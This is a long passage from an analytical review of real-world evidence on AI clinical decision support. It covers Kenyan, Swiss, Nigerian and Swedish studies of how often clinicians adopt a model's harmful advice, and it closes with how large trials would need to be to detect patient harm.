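The best real-world record of clinicians accepting a language model's errors comes from Penda Health, a private company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a non-physician licensed to diagnose and prescribe. In early 2024 the company added a button to its record system that sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o and displays the model's advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment.

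In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations, almost all of a random sample from July to September 2024. They could see the clinician's note from before the advice, the advice and the final note. They judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 consultations (7.8%), with major concerns in 37 and minor ones in 78. The final note included all of the potentially harmful advice in 25 of these consultations and part of it in 42. Together, these 67 consultations were 58% of those with potentially harmful advice and 4.6% of all consultations reviewed.

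The most common problems were unsuitable drugs (54 cases) and failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis (37), while 17 responses contained a wrong diagnosis.

Harmful advice from the model appeared in 67 final notes, but some clinicians may have written the same thing before they consulted it. An audit after the review found that most responses with major concerns involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's first note. When the model endorsed such an error, it failed to catch a mistake but didn't introduce one. Agweyu and colleagues don't report how many of the 67 were endorsements of this kind, and the audit didn't cover minor concerns, so the number of notes that the model made worse is unknown.

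This also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. Agweyu and colleagues infer that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice, because they adopted 58% of the harmful advice and 22% of the beneficial advice. But acting on beneficial advice meant changing the note. If the harmful advice was to keep a mistake already in the note, the clinician could "adopt" it by doing nothing, and clinicians made no changes in response to the model in 62% of all consultations. If all the harmful advice had been of this kind, and clinicians had left those notes alone as often as the rest, about 62% of it would have appeared in the final record, which is close to the observed 58%.

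Endorsements can't account for everything, though. In one case in the paper, a clinician followed a harmful recommendation and inappropriately prescribed an antibiotic. The audit also covered only 37 of the 115 harmful responses, and a single reviewer had flagged 10 of those.

In the harm chain, 7.8% is roughly e, although it counts all harmful advice, not just wrong diagnoses. The 58% is an upper limit on c × s. If clinicians had already written half of the 67 mistakes, the limit would fall to 29%, and the model would have made the record worse in 2.3% of consultations instead of 4.6%.

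Unlike ECG records, the first note provides evidence of what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. However, Agweyu and colleagues point out that a clinician may have had something in mind but not yet written it down, so even a change that matches the model's advice might have happened without it. Clinicians also chose when to press the button, and used it in about 47% of consultations, perhaps the harder ones. The study had no comparison group without the model, unlike the later Kenyan randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

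Reviewers also found 118 consultations in which the model's advice led clinicians to remove or reduce a risk in their own first notes. Harmful advice reached the final note in fewer consultations (67), but this doesn't show a net benefit to patients, because reviewers judged only the notes and some risks are far more serious than others.

### From the note to the patient

A diagnosis or prescription in a record shows what a clinician wrote, but not whether the patient was treated. The patient may never have bought the drug, or a colleague may have stopped it the next day. Among the 36 Swedish patients whose doctor accepted a false label, the label did not lead to starting an anticoagulant in 24.

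Patients can be treated by mistake without being injured. Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding in the records of the 12 patients who took anticoagulants by mistake. Five of the 12 had their diagnosis corrected after treatment had begun, either at a follow-up visit or by the regional service that supervises anticoagulant treatment.

Twelve patients are too few to measure h. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients per year on these drugs. If all 12 had taken them for a year and bled at that rate, the expected number of major bleeds would have been 0.35 to 0.52, and the chance of seeing none would still have been at least 59%.

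In Kenya, the company's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the consultations with harmful advice and found no adverse outcomes. This suggests that severe injury was not frequent, but the records might not include a patient who got worse and went to another clinic. Even if the team had found every injury, finding none among 67 patients would be compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 4%.

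Even a low injury rate can mean many injured patients when a tool is widely used. Clinicians used this one in 36,670 consultations in three months. If harmful advice reached the final note in 4.6% of them, as it did in the sample, about 1,670 notes would contain it. If 2% of those notes led to injury, about 33 patients would be injured, but a review of 67 such notes would still have about a one-in-four chance of finding no injuries.

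## What happened when diagnostic AI was tested on real patients?

Hospital records can show that a doctor accepted a wrong suggestion, but not how the patient would have fared without the software. Researchers can estimate that with a field trial, in which they randomly choose which clinicians or hospitals use the software and then compare patients' outcomes between the two groups.

Unlike vignette experiments with seeded errors, the field trials below tested the software at its actual error rate. Each result therefore combines the benefits of right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Such a result can contradict a forecast that the software will improve care, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the software misled clinicians, because benefits to some patients can hide injuries to others.

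### A list of possible diagnoses in Swiss emergency departments

*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial called DDX-BRO, which tested Isabel Pro in four Swiss emergency departments between June 2022 and June 2023. Isabel Pro is a program that lists possible diagnoses for a patient's symptoms. Each department switched between periods with and without the program, in random order. The 1,204 patients had abdominal pain, fainting, unexplained fever or vague complaints such as weakness. The researchers chose these symptoms because they are hard to diagnose, which should have given the program more mistakes to prevent.

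During the periods when the program was in use, a resident took the history, examined the patient, typed in the findings and received the list before deciding on further tests. Nurses reminded residents who forgot to use the program, and residents used it for 519 of the 559 patients.

The main outcome, "diagnostic quality risk", was a warning sign rather than a confirmed error. Patients had this warning sign if they died, sought unscheduled care or received a different diagnosis within 14 days, or if they unexpectedly moved from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours. To check this measure, senior emergency doctors reviewed 100 records in full. They found a missed chance to make the right diagnosis in 54% of the patients with the warning sign and in 4% of those without it.

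The warning sign appeared in 18% of patients both with the program (100 of 559) and without it (119 of 645). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30), where 1 means no difference and lower values favour the program.

The trial also tested a forecast, because the researchers had chosen its sample size by assuming that the program would cut the rate from 12% to 7%. They based that assumption on six studies that compared physicians' diagnoses before and after they consulted such software. A fall from 12% to 7% is an odds ratio of about 0.55, well outside the trial's interval. The forecast is closer to the interval in percentage points, because an odds ratio of 0.71, the interval's lower end, would have lowered the rate by 4.6 points. The trial doesn't show that the program is useless, but its effect was smaller than the before-and-after studies had predicted.

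One possible reason is that Isabel Pro, which is meant to make doctors consider more possibilities, barely changed how often they recorded an alternative to their main diagnosis. Discharge records listed no alternative for 79% of patients with the program and 78% without it. Doctors may have considered the extra diagnoses and ruled them out before discharge, or the program's list may have had little influence on them.

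One result looks like harm. Within seven days, 10% of patients in the program group had sought unscheduled care, compared with 7% of the others (odds ratio 1.60, interval 1.05 to 2.45). But this was one of 15 secondary comparisons with a p-value, and the only one below 0.05. If the program had no effect on anything and the 15 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be about 54%. The difference also didn't last:

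| Patients who had sought unscheduled care | With the program (559) | Without it (645) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 days | 30 | 29 |
| Within 7 days | 55 | 42 |
| Within 14 days | 67 | 68 |

In the second week, another 12 patients in the program group and 26 in the other group sought care. Patients in the program group may have come back sooner rather than more often, or the gap at seven days may have been due to chance. The same caution applies to a favourable result in the trial, a fall in changed diagnoses among women but not men.

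Hautz and colleagues offer several reasons why such programs had looked better in vignette studies. Doctors working from a vignette can only make errors of reasoning, and a list of diagnoses can correct some of those. In an emergency department, doctors also make mistakes because they didn't notice or ask about something important, and a program that has only what the doctor typed can't supply the missing information. Hautz and colleagues also note that in real practice facts emerge gradually and doctors are interrupted.

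These explanations are plausible, but the trial didn't test them. Residents in the four departments discussed every patient with a senior doctor before the patient left, so another possible explanation is that these discussions corrected many of the mistakes that the program would otherwise have prevented. They could also have caught mistakes that the program introduced, which would lower u in the harm chain. The trial is therefore weak evidence about doctors who work alone.

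### A language model in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers in Kenya often work alone, so software might have more opportunity to help or harm patients there. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial at 16 clinics run by Penda Health. The Kenyan safety review examined an earlier version of the company's assistant, which clinicians operated with a button. In the newer version, GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes automatically during the visit. It shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one.

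The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which patients had "treatment failure". Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

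Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). News reports gave different figures. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages.

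The two can point in opposite directions because the groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The AI group had 1,088 patients at the Zimmerman clinic and 90 at Pipeline, while the control group had 401 at Zimmerman and 585 at Pipeline. If treatment fails more often at one clinic, perhaps because its patients are sicker, the group with a larger share of its patients there will look worse even if the software makes no difference.

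An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall. The trial's statistical model avoids this reversal by accounting for differences in the underlying failure rate between clinics and between clinicians.

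The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 was the main analysis and is a better guide to the tool's effect than the raw ratio of about 1.08, but the gap between them shows that the result depends heavily on the adjustment. The estimates also favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's result towards the average, so these aren't 14 independent confirmations. Neither ratio establishes that the tool changed how many patients had a treatment failure.

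The trial does limit how harmful the tool's net effect could be. The researchers estimate that the effect was between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more. The estimate is less precise for the worst outcomes. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group went to hospital or died, and the interval for the odds ratio is 0.30 to 1.94.

### Better notes and unsafe alerts

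The tool had a much clearer effect on the clinicians' notes. The panel rated 2,000 consultations without knowing which group they came from. In the AI group, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for completeness. Each of these differences is unlikely to be due to chance.

Counts of specific decisions showed no such improvement. Clinicians with the AI used antibiotics correctly about as often as those without it, and there was no reliable difference in wrongly prescribed malaria drugs, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or referrals of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons included few patients. The antibiotic comparison had only 315, and its interval includes both a large benefit and a large loss. Still, the improvement was clearest where physicians judged the quality of a written record, and clinicians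 could copy the AI's wording into that record.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them. It rated 918 as safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

| Panel's view of the alert | Clinician followed it fully | Followed it partly | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
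| Neutral (40) | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians at least partly followed 60% of the unsafe alerts and 78% of the safe ones. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so they did filter out some unsafe advice. But they fully followed safe and unsafe alerts equally often. Partial adherence is hard to interpret because a clinician may have followed only the harmless part of an unsafe alert.

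The 60% is close to the 58% in the Kenyan safety review. It is better evidence that clinicians act on bad advice, because following a red alert usually means changing the note instead of leaving an existing mistake alone. But it isn't a switching rate, because the table doesn't show whether the clinician's plan was right before the alert appeared.

Failing to follow good advice fully was the more common problem. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Even if these included all 82 responses to neutral and unsafe alerts, the other 634 were responses to alerts the panel considered safe. Clinicians had followed only 180 of the safe alerts in full, so in at least 454 cases the panel faulted them for following good advice partly or not at all. An experiment that records only how often wrong advice misleads clinicians would not detect these cases.

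### Fewer errors on paper, about as many unwell patients

An earlier study of the same tool had more promising results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and its staff took part in the analysis.

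A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. Adjusting for clinic and patient differences hardly changed these figures, unlike in the later trial, because Penda had divided the clinicians within each clinic.

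Patient-reported outcomes differed much less. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group (p = 0.23). Unplanned return visits were also similarly common, at 6.0% and 6.2%. Only 38% of patients answered the call, and Korom and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

The published figures imply that the reviewing physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of records without the AI and 49% with it. If 57% of patients received flawed treatment and only about 4% were not better a week later, most of those errors either did no harm or did harm that a telephone call wouldn't detect. This is some of the most direct evidence on h, the chance that an uncaught error injures the patient, and it suggests that counting the errors reviewers find is a poor way to measure injuries.

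The physicians also often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement on whether a record contained a treatment error was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement makes a difference between two groups harder to find, so it can't explain why the AI group did better. But the physicians may also have shared a preference for fuller notes, which could explain it. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other.

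Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the records. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while physicians found 13% fewer. One explanation the researchers offer is that clinicians had been writing records to meet one language model's criteria, so another model was likely to rate them favorably.

The effect depended on how Penda managed the tool. In the first month, clinicians often ignored red alerts, and treatment errors fell by 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic and showed clinicians how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. After these changes, the reduction reached 13%. A vignette experiment with a new tool resembles the first month more than the period after these changes. Such coaching could also teach clinicians to accept more of the tool's bad advice.

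Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them in the AI group. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had created a danger, though voluntary reporting will miss some incidents. Two patients died after visits in which the software had raised red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the control group and never saw the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen. The alerts recommended giving oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

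### Nigerian patients seen twice

If reviewers reward a good note rather than good care, someone who has examined the patient should be less swayed by the note. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma saw 660 patients. For each patient, they wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments on it and wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient from scratch and decided on the treatment. Afterwards, the physician rated the health worker's two plans without being told which one was revised.

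The health workers' plans were not used to treat the patients, so the study can't show whether the model's advice helped or harmed them. The study falls between a vignette experiment and a trial because the patients were real and present, but the health workers knew that a physician would make the actual decisions.

The health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33% in response to the model's advice. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

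The physicians saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points. Missing or wrong diagnoses were as common as before. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell slightly, by 2.5 points from 38%, while useless tests became more common.

Abaluck and colleagues also asked three academic physicians to judge the plans for 59 of the patients from the written notes, with two reviewers for each patient. The researchers selected these patients mainly because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different.

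| Same 59 patients | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with any error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the AI's advice | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Original plans risking short-term harm | 50% | 91% |
| Change after the AI's advice | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
| Original plans risking long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
| Change after the AI's advice | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |

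All three improvements are statistically significant in the academic reviewers' ratings and none are in the on-site physicians' ratings, but the two sets of ratings disagree less than this suggests. The on-site physicians' figure of −3.6 is based on 59 patients and has a margin of error of about nine points, and the two sets of estimates for long-term harm are nearly the same. A stronger reason to doubt the benefit is that when on-site physicians rated the larger group of patients, the improvement in any error was close to zero.

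It is also unclear whether the academic reviewers or the physicians who had met the patients were right. Much of their disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model often recommended treatment. The academic reviewers had more training and may have given proper weight to the risk of strokes and heart attacks years later. The physicians who had met the patients may have had good reason to doubt that the patients would keep taking the drugs, or may have considered blood pressure irrelevant to a visit about something else.

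Laboratory tests gave a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including many whom the physician hadn't tested. After reading the model's comments, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one of each would have been positive. They dropped 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative. In the other case, the model had told the health worker to make sure that the malaria test was positive before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. For the three conditions together, the advice made no significant difference to whether patients would have received the right treatment.

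The health workers followed good advice only slightly more often than bad. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Health workers followed 37% of the changes that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that took it further away. They had been told in training that the model could be wrong and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with.

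This measure is imperfect because another language model, GPT-5, sorted the suggestions, and the physician's plan is only a stand-in for the right answer. But the results are consistent with those from the Kenyan alerts, where clinicians only partly filtered out unsafe advice, and from the vignette experiments, where clinicians often followed wrong advice. Studies of real patients have so far supported the vignette experiments on the narrower question of whether clinicians reliably reject bad suggestions.

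One explanation that Hautz and colleagues gave for the failure in Switzerland was that software in a clinic lacks information that a vignette would provide. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by replacing the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and running the model again. Its suggestions about tests improved a little, but those about drugs and general advice did not change reliably. The model still proposed more than one change per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Missing information therefore seems to explain only a small part of the problem, unless the physicians' descriptions also left out a lot.

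### Why better notes can leave patients no healthier

A process outcome measures what clinicians did or wrote, not what happened to the patient. In Kenya, process outcomes improved clearly but patient outcomes did not. The better notes may not have led to better care, or care may have improved too little for the trial to detect an effect on patients.

The Kenyan figures make the second explanation plausible. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and failures fell in proportion to errors, the 13% fall in errors found in the earlier study would reduce treatment failures from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. The expected benefit was even smaller, because many failures must have other causes. The trial was designed to detect a fall from 20 to 10, so a null result was to be expected even if the earlier study had measured the reduction in errors correctly.

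Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many patients in primary care have illnesses that pass without much treatment, so even much better reasoning may change their health very little. It may still matter greatly to an individual patient. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy whom a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, was about to send home with a cold. An alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A few such cases in thousands of visits would hardly change a trial's average, and the researchers think a study would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

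But the Nigerian study and the counts of specific decisions in Kenya suggest that reviewers also overrate the improvement. Both explanations are probably partly right. No study shows how much each contributes, because nobody has had physicians examine a large number of patients whose treatment followed the AI's advice.

Patient-reported outcomes can also be misleading. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate drugs sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients who expected a drug and got one were satisfied, whether or not they needed it. A tool that leads clinicians to withhold needless antibiotics could therefore improve care even as more patients seek it elsewhere.

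Vignette scores are also process outcomes, because experts judge answers against a written case, much as the academic reviewers in Kano judged plans against written notes. If higher scores don't necessarily mean healthier patients, wrong advice that lowers scores may not harm patients to the same degree.

### Mammography in Sweden

The best results so far come from the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women screened between April 2021 and December 2022. According to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 of them were in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group.

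In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using the software reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. They are a sensible measure of harm from missed disease because they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

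| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the researchers' goal of showing that screening with AI was at most 20% worse by this measure, but it did not show that AI prevented interval cancers.

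The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to patients. The figures in the table imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Despite those 76 extra cancers, the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused illness. Finding a cancer a year or two earlier may well help a woman, but the trial hasn't followed patients for long enough to show that.

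The enriched tests of mammography software gave reason to expect the opposite. Sensitivity fell with AI in the Karolinska experiment, and it fell by 32 points in the British test by Taib and colleagues on cancers that the software had missed. Such misses occur in 0.02% to 0.12% of screening examinations, which would mean about 11 to 64 in MASAI's AI group. If AI made radiologists miss an extra 32% of those, as in the British test, they would miss roughly 3 to 20 more cancers.

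MASAI's software and workflow differed from those in the British test, so the forecast could be well off. But even the higher figure is compatible with a net gain of 76. Radiologists may have been misled about as often as the test suggests, while the software's correct marks helped them find many more cancers than its errors caused them to miss. The trial therefore refutes a prediction that such software must make screening less sensitive, but not the finding that its mistakes can mislead radiologists.

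### Why did screening go better than general diagnosis?

Mammography software looks for one disease, and the image contains everything it uses, so it doesn't depend on a clinician to ask the right question first. Hautz and colleagues cite a review which estimated that decision-support systems, most of them built for a single disease, improved diagnosis by 9.9%. General programs like Isabel Pro have no comparable record. Two earlier randomised trials of general decision support, one with 10,663 patients in Belgium and the other with 1,902 outpatients, found no difference in diagnostic quality or error.

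The narrow task can't fully explain MASAI's result, because older computer-aided detection programs had the same task and didn't reliably increase the number of cancers detected. Today's software is more accurate, and MASAI also used it differently. The older programs only added marks, which radiologists could dismiss. In MASAI, the software also determined which mammograms got a second reader, and radiologists couldn't ignore that sorting. By contrast, Swiss residents could ignore the list of diagnoses they were given, and Kenyan clinicians often dismissed good alerts. MASAI tested sorting and marking together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

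A fixed workflow also makes errors easier to anticipate. The programme's managers know that a mammogram with a low score will have one reader, and can set the threshold accordingly. They could not plan this way for an AI that advises on any illness, when clinicians might accept, reject or partly follow its advice.

Finally, screening has an outcome that researchers can count. A woman whose cancer the radiologists missed will usually be diagnosed eventually. MASAI included about 106,000 women and had 175 interval cancers to compare. In emergency medicine and primary care, a patient may return because the diagnosis was wrong, because the right treatment didn't work or because of a new illness. Counting all these return visits together makes a real effect of the software harder to detect.

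The contrast between the Swedish MASAI trial and the Kenyan trial is also partly due to what their researchers tested. The Kenyan researchers looked for a benefit and didn't find a significant one. MASAI's researchers tested whether AI was at most 20% worse, while saving radiologists' time. The Kenyan interval of 0.55 to 1.08 would have passed the same 20% test if the researchers had chosen it in advance, while the Swiss interval of 0.71 to 1.30 would have failed. The Kenyan trial and MASAI are more alike on their main patient outcomes than their reputations suggest. MASAI's advantages are its higher sensitivity and the reading work it saved.

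### How much harm could the trials have missed?

None of the three randomised trials found a significant worsening in its main outcome. The upper end of each trial's confidence interval is the largest net worsening from the software that is compatible with its data.

| Trial and outcome | Rate without the software, per 1,000 patients | Largest net increase within the 95% interval, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
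| DDX-BRO: diagnostic quality risk | 184 | 43 |
| Kenya: treatment failure | 20 | 1 |
| Kenya: hospital admission or death | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| MASAI: interval cancer | 1.8 | 0.3 |

The hypothetical harm-chain example gave about 0.5 injuries per 1,000 consultations. In the Kenyan safety review, 4.6% of notes had harmful advice. If 2% of those cases led to injury, the rate would be 0.9 per 1,000. DDX-BRO couldn't have detected an increase of either size. The Kenyan trial could barely have detected one in treatment failures, and only if good advice had not prevented other failures.

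Two of the trials also assessed whether the software had caused injuries. In Switzerland, 94 patients had serious adverse events, and the investigators judged none of them to be related to the program. In Kenya, an independent panel reviewed 27 hospital admissions and six deaths and attributed none to the AI. These judgments address the harm suggested by vignette experiments more directly than the averages do. But reviewers may not recognise that a suggestion changed a clinician's mind, especially if the clinician might have made the same mistake alone. Even if the Kenyan panel would have recognised every such injury, finding none among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per 1,000.

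## Why are field trials scarce, and which studies could close the gap?

Researchers have run many randomised trials of medical AI, but hardly any could show whether wrong suggestions injure patients. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) covers 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023, including 37 in gastroenterology and 11 in radiology. The median trial had 359 patients. In 46 trials the main outcome was a measure of diagnostic yield or performance, such as the share of patients in whom a doctor found a growth. Researchers designed 81 of the trials to show that AI was better and the other five to show that it was no worse, so none had harm from wrong advice as its main question.

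Gastroenterology leads in field trials partly because its researchers have more need to randomise patients. A doctor who finds a growth during a colonoscopy usually removes it, so a second look at the same bowel is useless as a comparison. Radiologists can read the same image with and without AI, so researchers can compare the two without randomising. Growths are also common and the doctor sees them at once, so colonoscopy trials can be small and quick.

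Finding more growths may not prevent more cancer. Hall (2025) reports in *Meta-Analysis Examines Impact of AI in Radiology for Cancer Detection* on a review of 49 randomised trials, 39 of them on colorectal cancer. AI increased the detection of adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, by 22%, but did not significantly change the detection of advanced adenomas or cancers. None of the 49 trials measured what happened to patients afterwards. MASAI's results on interval cancers came out two months later.

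For software that suggests diagnoses, the count is much lower. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) searched for randomised trials up to March 2026 and found five, four of them in radiology. The fifth, a Japanese trial by Harada and colleagues, used written cases. The review's count is only a rough guide because the review contains mistakes. It lists 58 physicians in the Harada trial instead of 22, and it cites a paper on brain bleeds when describing a chest X-ray trial. It also leaves out DDX-BRO, perhaps because that trial's main outcome wasn't diagnostic accuracy.

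*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026), a review of hospital and general medicine, found a similar shortage, with six randomised trials and three other studies of AI advice to clinicians. Most were about sepsis warnings or AI readings of ECGs. One of the randomised trials gave physicians standard cases instead of patients, and only one had deaths as its main outcome.

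Many studies have examined language models in medicine, but few have involved patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, counted 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, and only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real patient data.

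These totals don't show a trend, because the reviews used different criteria for including trials. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, searched up to January 2026 and found 54 trials. That is fewer than Han and colleagues had found two years earlier, partly because the newer review excluded studies done only in radiology. Just 15 of the 54 tested prediction or decision support, and many of the others tested chatbots and apps for patients.

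### How many patients would a trial need?

Suppose that 2.0% of patients have a bad outcome without the software and that the software raises this to 2.2%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of patients needed in each group is then

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

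p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power at the 5% significance level. With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.022, the formula gives about 81,000 patients per group. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

| Bad outcomes per 1,000 patients, without and with the software | Patients needed per group |
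|---|---|
| 20 and 10 (the fall that the Kenyan trial was designed to detect) | 2,300 |
| 20 and 22 | 81,000 |
| 20 and 20.5 (the harm in the invented example) | 1,250,000 |
| 1 and 1.5 (the same harm, with a narrower outcome) | 78,000 |

These figures assume that every patient is independent of the others, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample by a "design effect":

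design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ measures how similar outcomes are among patients of the same clinician, from 0 (no more similar than among other patients) to 1 (identical). *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the report of the Kenyan trial, assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. Under the same assumptions, detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% would take about 242,000 patients and 2,700 clinicians, compared with the trial's 103 clinicians.

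Following each clinician for longer would help only up to a point, because with this ρ even an unlimited number of patients from one clinician provides no more information than about 178 independent patients. The trial would therefore need at least 900 clinicians, however long it ran.

Large trials also take a long time. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 86 days, and at that pace enrolling 242,000 would take nearly six years. Because of the cost and logistics, the researchers and their partners decided against a larger trial that could detect changes in hospital admissions and deaths. Simulations suggested that it would need more than 100,000 patients.

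Very large trials are possible when the outcome is already in patients' records. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials. One of them introduced AI stethoscopes into routine care in Britain and covered 1.55 million people. The trial's main outcome, new diagnoses of heart failure, didn't change significantly. Even a trial of that size would be too small to detect a rise in injuries from 20 to 20.5 per 1,000 patients.

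Some studies have enough patients to measure health outcomes but don't measure them. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies, the largest of which had 30,405 patients. None measured patients' health, although the larger ones could have, according to the review. Companies may also have little reason to pay for outcome trials. When Han and colleagues wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared nearly 300 AI devices, only a few of which had been tested in a randomised trial.

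### Contamination, updates and the choice of outcome

Contamination occurs in a trial when the control group gets some of the treatment, which can happen if clinicians with the software share what they learn from it with colleagues who don't have it. The Kenyan researchers limited this by tying the tool to individual logins, but a configuration error temporarily gave some control clinicians access, affecting 45 consultations. Another 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups. Individual logins also can't prevent a control clinician from consulting a chatbot on a phone.

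Contamination makes the two groups more alike, so both benefit and harm are harder to detect. If a fifth of control patients in effect receive the software's advice, the difference between the groups shrinks by a fifth and the trial needs 56% more patients to detect it. Randomising whole clinics would reduce the problem, but it would also increase the number of patients needed, because the patients within each clinic would form one large cluster.

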